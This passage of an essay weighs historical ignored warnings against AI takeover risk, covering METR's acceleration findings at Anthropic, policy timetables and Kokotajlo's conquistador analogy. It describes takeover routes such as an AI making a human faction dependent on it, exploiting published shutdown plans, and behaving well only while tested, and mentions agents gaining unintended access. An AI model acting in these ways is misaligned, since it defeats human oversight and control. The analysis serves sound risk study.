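Both kingdoms understand the situation and are acting reasonably, but they can't settle because no court or army will make the rival keep its promise once it is stronger. Fearon thought this might explain why Finland refused in 1939 to give the Soviet Union some small islands in the Gulf of Finland. The islands were worth little in themselves, but the Finns feared Stalin would use them to demand more.

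A government that expected its rival to build superintelligence within a year would be in the older kingdom's position. The rival might sincerely promise to share the benefits and leave other countries alone, but could change its mind once it had superintelligence. Governments therefore have a better chance of a stable agreement if they act before the balance of power shifts and limit whatever would shift it. People trying to bargain with AI systems that were about to become much more capable would have the same difficulty.

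### Somalia, 2010–11

In August 2010 the US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) warned that poor rains were likely in the Horn of Africa. The rains failed that autumn. In March 2011 FEWS NET said that parts of southern Somalia could suffer famine if the spring rains also failed. The spring rains failed as well. Donors gave some money during these months, but the large response began only after the United Nations declared a famine on 20 July 2011, eleven months after the first warning.

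Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson estimated in a 2013 study for FEWS NET and the UN's food agency that the crisis killed about 258,000 people between October 2010 and April 2012, more than half of them children under five. UN officials have since pointed out that about half the deaths came before the declaration.

Most donors had not dismissed the forecasts. *A Dangerous Delay*, a 2012 report by Oxfam and Save the Children, blamed a system that released large sums only once the crisis was certain and pictures of starving children had appeared. Rob Bailey of the think tank Chatham House added a political explanation in *Managing Famine Risk* (2013). Al-Shabaab, an armed Islamist group, controlled most of the famine area. A minister who approved aid might later have to explain why some of it had reached terrorists, but was unlikely to get credit for preventing a famine.

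After the declaration, the United States loosened the rules that had made charities afraid of prosecution, and agencies got cash to large numbers of people through local traders and money-transfer firms. They could have done much of this months earlier, so the famine was a timing failure for the people an earlier response would have saved. It would not have saved everyone who died, because al-Shabaab would still have kept aid from many people. The group also threatened aid workers, and the World Food Programme had pulled out of much of the south in January 2010.

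The delay in 2011 wasn't inevitable either. When drought threatened Somalia again in early 2017, donors responded within a few months, although al-Shabaab still held much of the countryside. Far fewer people died, and the UN did not have to declare a famine. Remembering 2011 helped donors decide faster, but people deciding whether to act on a warning of AI takeover will have no previous takeover to remember.

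### Japan before and after Perry

Japan's rulers also wasted most of their warning, but they got a second chance. In 1844 King William II of the Netherlands, the only European country allowed to trade with Japan, wrote to the shogun, Japan's military ruler. He described how Britain had just defeated China in the First Opium War and how steamships were bringing distant countries closer. He advised Japan to open itself to trade before somebody forced it to. The shogun's officials replied the next year that ancestral law did not allow it.

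In 1852 the Dutch gave a more specific warning that an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry was coming to demand a treaty. The shogun's chief minister, Abe Masahiro, told a few of the great lords. Some officials suspected the Dutch of trying to win better terms for their own trade, and stronger coastal defences would have been expensive. When Perry arrived near Edo (now Tokyo) in July 1853 with four warships, Japan had no way to make him leave.

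In 1842, news from China had led the shogun's government to drop a standing order to fire on foreign ships. But the government had done very little to prepare for a squadron it couldn't turn away.

In March 1854, after Perry had returned with more ships, the Japanese government signed a treaty that opened two ports. Further treaties in 1858 fixed low tariffs and exempted foreigners from Japanese courts. But Perry had not come to conquer Japan, and Britain, France and the United States soon had wars elsewhere, so Japan had time to reform. It lifted its ban on building large ships within months of Perry's first visit, and in 1855 it opened a naval school at Nagasaki with Dutch instructors and a steamship from the Dutch king. The shogunate was overthrown in 1868, and the new government rebuilt the army, the schools and the tax system. By 1911 Japan had got rid of the unequal treaty terms.

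Japan had two deadlines. Its chance to keep the Americans out ended by 1853, but its chance to remain independent lasted for decades. The shogunate missed the first deadline and lost power partly as a result, while the country met the second. People who disagree about how long the world has to deal with AI may similarly have different deadlines in mind. AI agents could do serious damage for the first time soon, and people could still have years after that to prevent a takeover.

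### Evidence that the window is short

The strongest recent evidence that AI progress is speeding up comes from METR, which had staff at Anthropic from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on models, staffing and computing power. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear goals.

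The public part of the case rests on an index that combines many test scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

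METR acknowledged that the estimate is shaky, and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR also found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers had seen "signs of life". Outsiders can't check the central conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster, which is a sensible reason, but the removal means governments must make urgent decisions on evidence they haven't seen.

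Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the removed evidence, thinks the finding is more alarming than it sounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she estimates that the work of Anthropic's researchers has sped up about tenfold. Models improve through more computing power and better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two are equally important, so improving methods three times as fast with the same computing power takes nine times the work (3 × 3). Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to about ten. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up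 of about twelvefold.

If AI speeds up research that much, the research should produce better AI, which would speed up research again. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of this loop gives superintelligence within a year. She calls her estimates very uncertain, and the loop could weaken if experiments run short of computing power or good ideas become scarce. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

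An earlier analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, has numbers close to those in the example at the start of this section. It measured the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete by how long they take a person. That length had been doubling about every seven months, but among models released in 2024 and 2025 it doubled about every three and a half. The analysis warned that the faster doubling might be an artefact of METR's choice of tasks, and in one of the three possible trends it plotted, the doubling time returned to seven months by the end of 2026. The length of coding tasks is also not a direct measure of danger. Still, anyone who had planned for the slower rate would have had half as much time as they expected.

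### The threshold that Anthropic met

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). According to a document dated the previous day, Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the expected course of the research.

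Even so, the warning may have come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold by then, almost four months before the announcement. In August, Anthropic had publicly reported that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

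This can happen even if everyone acts in good faith. A company that measures something new will be unsure whether the answer is 1.9 or 2.1 and will want to check before announcing it. But checking takes time, and in the fast version of the worked example, four months is long enough for more than one doubling. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure, so later checks may take longer.

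Some experts who follow AI closely did not expect the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because people inside the companies had been saying for some time that things were moving fast.

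Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, does not expect experts to settle their disagreements in time. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), an essay in TIME, he put the chance that superhuman AI kills everyone at about 50%, which he said was not a precise figure but reflected how many basic questions remain open. He thinks what people do over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, and they should pause AI development now. Andrea Miotti, who campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, reached a similar conclusion a few days earlier. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments not to wait for another warning shot.

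Irving's argument depends on evidence arriving more slowly than danger, not on the risk being 50%. A reader who thinks the risk is 5% could still accept that waiting won't reveal the answer in time, and then decide whether a 5% risk justifies a pause.

### Evidence that the window is longer

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for a slower timetable in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the world, but over decades, as electricity did. Factories had electric motors for about 40 years before most of the gains appeared, because owners had to rebuild the factories and reorganise the work to make good use of them. Hospitals, banks and courts are even slower to adopt new tools, since mistakes there can do serious harm and regulators oversee them closely.

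Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what an AI can do from how much power it has. They argue that a very capable system is dangerous mainly if people connect it to important systems, and that people can refuse to do so until it has proved reliable in less important work. They worry that drastic measures taken too soon would do harm. Allowing only a few companies to build advanced AI, for example, would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of those companies failed. They would rather make society resilient through better defences against hacking and better ways to find out what AI is doing.

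They have since tried to correct some misreadings. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable, and that AI can gain abilities rapidly while changing the world slowly. Later that year they published a joint statement with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and then escapes human control. The two groups agreed that AI would no longer be a normal technology if developers soon built and deployed systems that could do everything people can. They also agreed that a secret explosion in AI ability would be bad, and that governments should watch for one.

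METR's finding therefore doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because it is about how fast one company improves its models, while their main claim is about how fast everyone else adopts them. But AI companies are an exception to their account of slow adoption. A hospital may take ten years to trust a new system, but Anthropic can use a new model in its own research as soon as it works. If takeover risk comes mainly from models inside the companies that build them, slow adoption elsewhere gives little protection. Slow adoption also may not limit what models can access, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face obtained access that nobody had meant to give them.

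Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a system would need much more than a company's computers to gain decisive control over humanity's future. It would also need money, equipment and people willing to act for it, which would take time to acquire. This reply is stronger for takeover than for expensive accidents. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues found the same split among people who study automated AI research. Some expect rapid acceleration and a loss of human control, while others see AI research tools as a mundane extension of existing software.

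### Whether 2023 was too early

In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model. Dario Amodei now wants to slow AI down, but he still thinks a pause "made little sense back then". He writes that the question was always what people would do with the extra time. Models in 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, and Amodei compares studying their safety to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, so he thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

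He is probably right about the research. A six-month pause in 2023 would have delayed every later model by up to six months, so researchers would have had no more time between the first models worth studying and the first dangerous ones, whereas a pause now would give them more.

But research is only part of the response. A pause in 2023 would also have given governments six more months to persuade one another, write laws and train inspectors, none of which requires a model that can deceive people. The open letter asked developers to use the time to agree on shared safety rules and work with governments on oversight. Amodei's own account of politics in *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports this objection. He complains that Congress can take several years to act while AI goes from "an amusing toy" to something like a country of geniuses, and worries that governments are at least a year behind.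 If a law takes three years, work on it has to start three years before it is needed.

In the same essay he explains why Anthropic held back, citing Collingridge's dilemma. He says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Most politicians were also unconvinced. The company therefore supported laws that made developers disclose more, such as those in California, New York and Illinois, and hoped to use the resulting evidence to write better rules later.

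This is a good argument against detailed rules, but a weaker one against preparing to act. Congress could have created an agency with trained staff and a narrow emergency power to halt a model, and left the technical tests until later. That power might have been open to abuse, or the agency might have spent three years on the wrong problems, but starting from nothing in an emergency is more dangerous. It is far from certain that a pause in 2023 would have produced such an agency, since governments had three years without a pause and did not create one.

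### The timetables on offer

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He wanted people's ability to govern AI to grow as fast as AI does (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026).

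The next day, the UN chief told the Security Council that the framework should contain common baselines for the most advanced systems, common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, and matching safeguards (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned in a speech that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. He wants countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks.

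Both plans could produce an agreement by about November 2027. Countries would then have to put it into effect. If that took another year, which would be quick, the response would be ready in November 2028.

| Who | What they expect | When | Would a response in November 2028 be in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI agents might be able to take over the internet | March to September 2027 | No |
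| Cotra | Superintelligence, if the acceleration compounds | By about November 2027 | No |
| Irving | People's actions will have decided the outcome | October 2028 to October 2036 | Probably |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI transforms the economy | Over decades | Yes |

The rows in the table describe different events, only some of which would end the chance to act. Amodei's swarm might do enormous damage and still leave people able to respond, as they were after Perry's arrival. Cotra's date is an extrapolation, not her forecast. Still, the table shows why informed people can disagree about whether a one-year timetable is reckless or leisurely.

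A faster response would help even if that dispute remains unsettled. If the lead time is equally likely to be anything from 12 to 36 months, a response that takes 21 months has about a 63% chance of being ready in time. Cutting it to 15 months raises the chance to about 88%. But hurried rules are more likely to be bad, and a bad agreement can be hard to replace, so there is reason to hurry first with the measures that are easiest to reverse.

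### How many people have to agree

An agreement that includes every country takes a long time to negotiate, and averting the danger may not require one. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, began with only 24 countries and the European Community. They signed it in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. The treaty could take effect once 11 countries that accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the harmful chemicals had ratified it. It took effect in January 1989, and every country has since joined.

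Irving has suggested that an even smaller group, fewer than ten people, could slow AI down if they agreed to. The group would include the heads of the leading companies and the leaders of a couple of countries. Some of them already say they want to. Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously, according to Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*.

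Persuading eight people is quicker than persuading a hundred governments, but any one of the eight who can't be persuaded can block a decision. The White House pushed back against Amodei's call, and The Brussels Times reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed. Irving has complained that company heads will discuss only steps that everyone takes together.

A small group also has less right to decide for everyone else. At the Barbados summit the host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Countries that had no say in an agreement may see it as a way for rich countries to keep AI for themselves, and some may refuse to follow it. Their refusal matters little for the first few months, when hardly any of them could build the most advanced systems, but it matters much more once they can.

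The worked example roughly shows what a small group could achieve. Suppose the danger doubles every three months, the leading developers would reach a critical level in month 12, and everyone else is six months behind. If the leaders stop in time, the others still reach that level in month 18, three months before the 21-month response is ready. Developers who rely on copying the leaders would probably slow down too, which might make up those three months. Otherwise, the leaders would have to use the six months they gained to persuade the others to join, or find a way to build the response faster.

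## What the historical cases can and cannot show about AI

Rewa, Miantonomi and Malo warned about other humans, who came by ship and wanted land. An AI system would be a very different opponent, so their experience may not be a guide to it. The best-known attempt to draw lessons about AI takeover from historical conquests is Daniel Kokotajlo's blog post *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind the *AI 2027* scenario, was answering people who thought an AI could take over only if it was stronger than the rest of the world combined.

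### Three conquerors

He offered three counterexamples from the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses, and two years later he held the Aztec capital, a city of more than 200,000 people. Pizarro used 168 men to seize the Inca ruler. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, set out in 1506 to capture the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand soldiers, and by 1513 he held several of the most important ports.

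Their enemies vastly outnumbered all three men. They knew little about the places they were attacking, and they spent a surprising amount of time fighting their own side. Cortés even had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him. The invaders had better weapons, but Kokotajlo doubted that weapons were the whole explanation. He thought that 500 local warriors would not have conquered Mexico even if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them to use it. He guessed that the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because the Spanish and Portuguese had been practising in the Canary Islands and along the coast of Africa.

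By analogy, a moderate advantage in technology and cunning might be enough for an AI to take over. The AI would not need miraculous weapons or the power to talk anyone into anything. It could also work through people, for example by advising one human faction until that faction had beaten the others and could no longer manage without the AI.

Several readers objected that he had left out disease, which they considered the main cause. One of them, Matthew Barnett, pointed out that an epidemic had killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, setting off the civil war that Atahualpa had just won. Europeans could not conquer most of Africa, where people had more immunity to Old World diseases, until the late nineteenth century. Barnett argued that if disease was the main cause, the lesson is to worry about AI that can design a pandemic.

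Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Afonso, and that Cortés had taken the Aztec ruler hostage and found allies before smallpox reached the Aztecs. Even if an epidemic had killed 90% of the population, the survivors would still have greatly outnumbered the Spaniards. Barnett thought a society that loses 90% of its people loses far more than 90% of its power, because too few people are left to give orders or carry them out. Another reader quoted a military historian who considered the Spanish advantage in weapons, horses and disciplined formations overwhelming, and the Portuguese warships practically unbeatable. If so, the three conquests would be much weaker evidence of what a moderate advantage can do.

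Kokotajlo added a caveat to his conclusion, "In times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew it after reading three history books. He should probably have kept part of it. By his own figures, Cortés made his final assault with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so the Spaniards were roughly 1% of the army. They joined a rebellion against the Aztecs and later took it over. This took skill, as Kokotajlo says, but it also required many people who already hated the Aztecs. An AI today could also find many potential allies among rival governments and companies, with or without an epidemic.

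He also denied cherry-picking his cases. He argued that three such conquerors from one corner of Europe in one generation could hardly be a coincidence, and he had predicted a third before he found Afonso. But he was wrong to suggest that the conquistadors rarely failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four survived. Narváez had much the same equipment as Cortés, but he found no empire with a single ruler to seize. Afonso also failed to take Aden, at the mouth of the Red Sea, in 1513.

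The post claims only that a small force can "occasionally" conquer a large region, and the three cases are enough to establish that. They refute the idea that an AI would have to be stronger than everyone else combined to take over, but they don't show the odds of success.

### Why failures are easy to find

Rewa's and Malo's warnings have a similar limitation. People quote them because they came true and the response failed, and anyone looking for ignored warnings will start with the societies that fell.

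The lake district shows how misleading this can be. Its engineers warned about 360 lakes, and 90 of those warnings were true. Suppose 60 of the 90 threatened towns dug their channels in time and the other 30 flooded. A historian who visits the 30 flooded towns will find that each had ignored or mishandled a correct warning.

| | All 360 warnings | The 30 warnings the historian finds |
|---|---|---|
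| Share of warnings that were true | 25% | 100% |
| Share of true warnings that failed to save the town | 33% | 100% |

A historian who studied only 30 flooded towns could learn a great deal about how those towns went wrong, but not how often towns go wrong. Visiting towns that stayed dry would help less than expected, because a town that drained a dangerous lake in time looks much like one that was never in danger. Similarly, people still argue about whether the year-2000 computer bug was a serious danger that programmers fixed or a false alarm.

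People also tend to forget false warnings. The leaders of Massachusetts heard about Indian plots almost every year, and hardly anyone remembers the ones that came to nothing. AI has had some false alarms too. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would misuse it, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

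The wording of the old warnings is another problem. White men with interests of their own reported what Rewa, Miantonomi and Lobengula said, and two of those reporters may have already known how things turned out when they chose the words. Malo's and Witbooi's letters are much better evidence because Malo and Witbooi wrote them before the events they predicted.

Most of the colonial cases also belong to a single wave of expansion by a few European states with similar weapons, so they are not independent of each other. Ten peoples' failures to stop the British Empire are closer to one test than to ten.

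### A wider sample

A better approach is to study whole groups of states, regardless of what happened to them. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) used this approach to test a claim that many political scientists had treated as a law. The claim was that when one state threatens to dominate the rest, the others strengthen themselves and form alliances against it, so lasting domination is rare. Almost all the evidence for this came from modern Europe and the twentieth century. The book's eight case studies cover other times and places, including Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, ancient China and the Americas.

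They counted a state as balancing only if it was trying to check the power that might dominate the whole system. It could do this by making alliances or by strengthening itself, for instance by copying the stronger state's weapons and methods. A state that joined the strongest power against a local rival, as Uncas did, would not count. They looked at what the states did as well as how things ended, because one state came to dominate the others "over and over again" in their cases, and the endings alone would have settled the matter.

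The editors suggested several reasons why balancing might fail. Distant states can leave the fighting to those nearer the danger, and a rising power can buy off some of its opponents. Reforms that would strengthen a state usually hurt somebody powerful inside it. States may also disagree about which of several strong neighbours is the real threat, and by combining against the old one they can help a new one rise. These reasons are much the same as those behind the failures of Athens, the Pequots and the Herero, but the editors did not choose their cases by looking for ignored warnings.

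The book's conclusion also tallies, in decades, how power was distributed across most of known international history. According to a blog post about the book, *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History* (2008), the findings show that balancing played a role only about half of the time. That is less gloomy than the eight case studies alone, which is a reason to be careful with even a few well-chosen cases.

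The share of decades in which one state dominates a region does not measure how often resistance succeeds, so a share of 50% would not mean that people have a 50% chance of stopping an AI takeover. Suppose ten states in turn try to dominate a region. Their neighbours defeat the first nine over a century, and the tenth wins and rules for 300 years. One state dominates for 75% of the decades, although resistance worked nine times out of ten. The share would also be 75% if no state had tried for a century and the first to try had won and ruled for 300 years.

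In *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009), Nexon reviewed four books on the balance of power and found strong evidence against the idea that a balance is the normal condition of international politics. But he also described growing disagreement about what counts as balancing, and more cases would qualify under a looser definition. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a Duck of Minerva blog post about his review, he allowed that a weak version of the theory might survive if it separated how states behave from the outcomes. States may often resist a rising power and still lose to it, so counting attempts would make warnings look more useful than counting successes would.

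*Balancing in Ancient China* compares one such defeat with a success. States in ancient China resisted the kingdom of Qin, which had conquered them all by 221 BC. States in Europe resisted the Habsburgs, who never united the continent. The chapter attributes the difference mainly to Qin's strategy. If that is right, people can respond about as well as others did elsewhere and still lose because their opponent is cleverer.

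Whether states unite against a threat also depends on the kind of power they face. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson 2010) examines alliances over the last five centuries. European states often combined against a threatening power on the continent, but they were much less likely to combine against the leading sea power, and more often allied with it. Levy and Thompson argue that this was because sea powers cared more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers. Most people likewise encounter AI as a useful product, so they may be slower to unite against it than against an army. But the study is about great powers, and weaker peoples did lose territory to sea powers. Māori and the Ndebele lost their land to Britain, the leading sea power of the day, which had also offered them trade.

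Some weaker states did keep their independence. Ethiopia defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, and Siam (now Thailand) gave up outlying territories to Britain and France but kept its core. A fair comparison would include them alongside Hawaii and the Ndebele. A researcher would first list every state in a region that faced a much stronger power in a given period, whether or not it survived. For each state, the researcher would then find out whether anyone gave a warning, what they proposed and what the rulers did about it, preferably from documents written before the outcome was known. The researcher would also have to include warnings about invaders who never came. Only then could the researcher compare states that acted on a warning with states that had similar weapons, geography and exposure to disease but did not act on one.

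### How AI differs from a conqueror

Even a perfect study of conquest would not show whether AI is similar enough to past conquerors for the results to apply. The biggest difference favours people. Lobengula could not stop Britain from making machine guns, but people build AI and can choose not to, although competition makes that harder.

A second difference is that the danger does not yet exist in full. In 1840 nobody at Waitangi doubted that the British were real or that they had taken land elsewhere. Today's AI systems can't take over the world, and nobody knows whether later ones will be able to or will try. People have time that Lobengula lacked by 1893, but also better grounds for doubt. A sceptic can accept every historical case and still think the warning about AI is false, because the fact that earlier warnings were true is not evidence that this one is.

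Conquerors often hid their aims, as Pizarro did when he told Atahualpa that he came in peace. But Pizarro had not read the Incas' plans for dealing with him, whereas an AI model's training text can include researchers' proposals for catching a deceptive model and governments' published plans for shutting one down. This makes a hostile AI harder to surprise. On the other hand, developers can do what Atahualpa could not, which is to test how a model behaves in many staged situations and examine its internal workings. A model that recognises a test, however, may behave well only until the test is over.

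AI developers who warn of a takeover also profit from the technology they warn about. Rhodes's agents played down the danger to Lobengula, whereas the head of an AI company may say that his industry's products could end in catastrophe while continuing to release them. The warning is harder to judge as a result, and some listeners take it more seriously because it seems to be against his interests, while others dismiss it as advertising. But he should find it easier to act on the warning than Rewa and Malo did, because he can order his own company to stop, and they had no authority over the British or the Americans.

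AI systems can increase in number much faster than settlers did, which puts people at a disadvantage. New Zealand had about 2,000 European settlers in 1840, and they did not outnumber Māori until about 1858. A company with enough computers can start thousands of copies of a model in an afternoon. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to be good at working together even while they compete, as the quarrelling conquistadors were. Still, every copy needs hardware to run on. Identical copies also have the same weaknesses, so a method that catches one should work on the rest until they adapt.

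### Which lessons carry over

The lesson about perception also holds for AI, but it is harder to apply there. Unlike Rewa and Miantonomi, people who warn about an AI takeover cannot point to an earlier victim, so they must rely on arguments and on incidents that others can explain away. But historical records include few false alarms, so disbelief looks more foolish in hindsight than it usually was. The historical cases are therefore a good reason to investigate a warning early, but a much weaker reason to believe it.

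Of the historical lessons, the one about coordination applies most directly to AI. A party that distrusts its allies, or hopes they will do the work, has the same reasons to hold back whether the danger is an army or an AI system. The wider sample also supports this lesson, so it does not depend on a few tragic cases. Some details differ, since AI developers don't have to fight side by side and risk their lives, and they can check on one another while they slow down. But the Greek alliance against Philip could have done without a few small cities, whereas one leading developer that refuses to slow down might be enough to cause the disaster the others are trying to avoid.

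The Ndebele were weaker than their opponents, but people are, for now, much stronger than any AI system. Atahualpa, who misjudged a much smaller enemy, is therefore a closer parallel than Lobengula. Kokotajlo's cases are most useful as a warning that the stronger side can lose if it lets a clever opponent get close. If people come to depend on AI too heavily to switch it off, their position will become more like Lobengula's.

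As in the historical cases, delay can use up the chance to act on a warning about AI, but those cases don't show how long that chance will last. Athens had 13 years after Demosthenes' first speech against Philip, and Hawaii had more than 50 after Malo's letter, whereas estimates for AI range from months to decades.

Conquered peoples could also recover some of what they had lost. Zimbabwe became independent under majority rule in 1980 and Namibia in 1990, although independence could not undo the deaths. An AI takeover, as defined here, would leave people no way to regain control.
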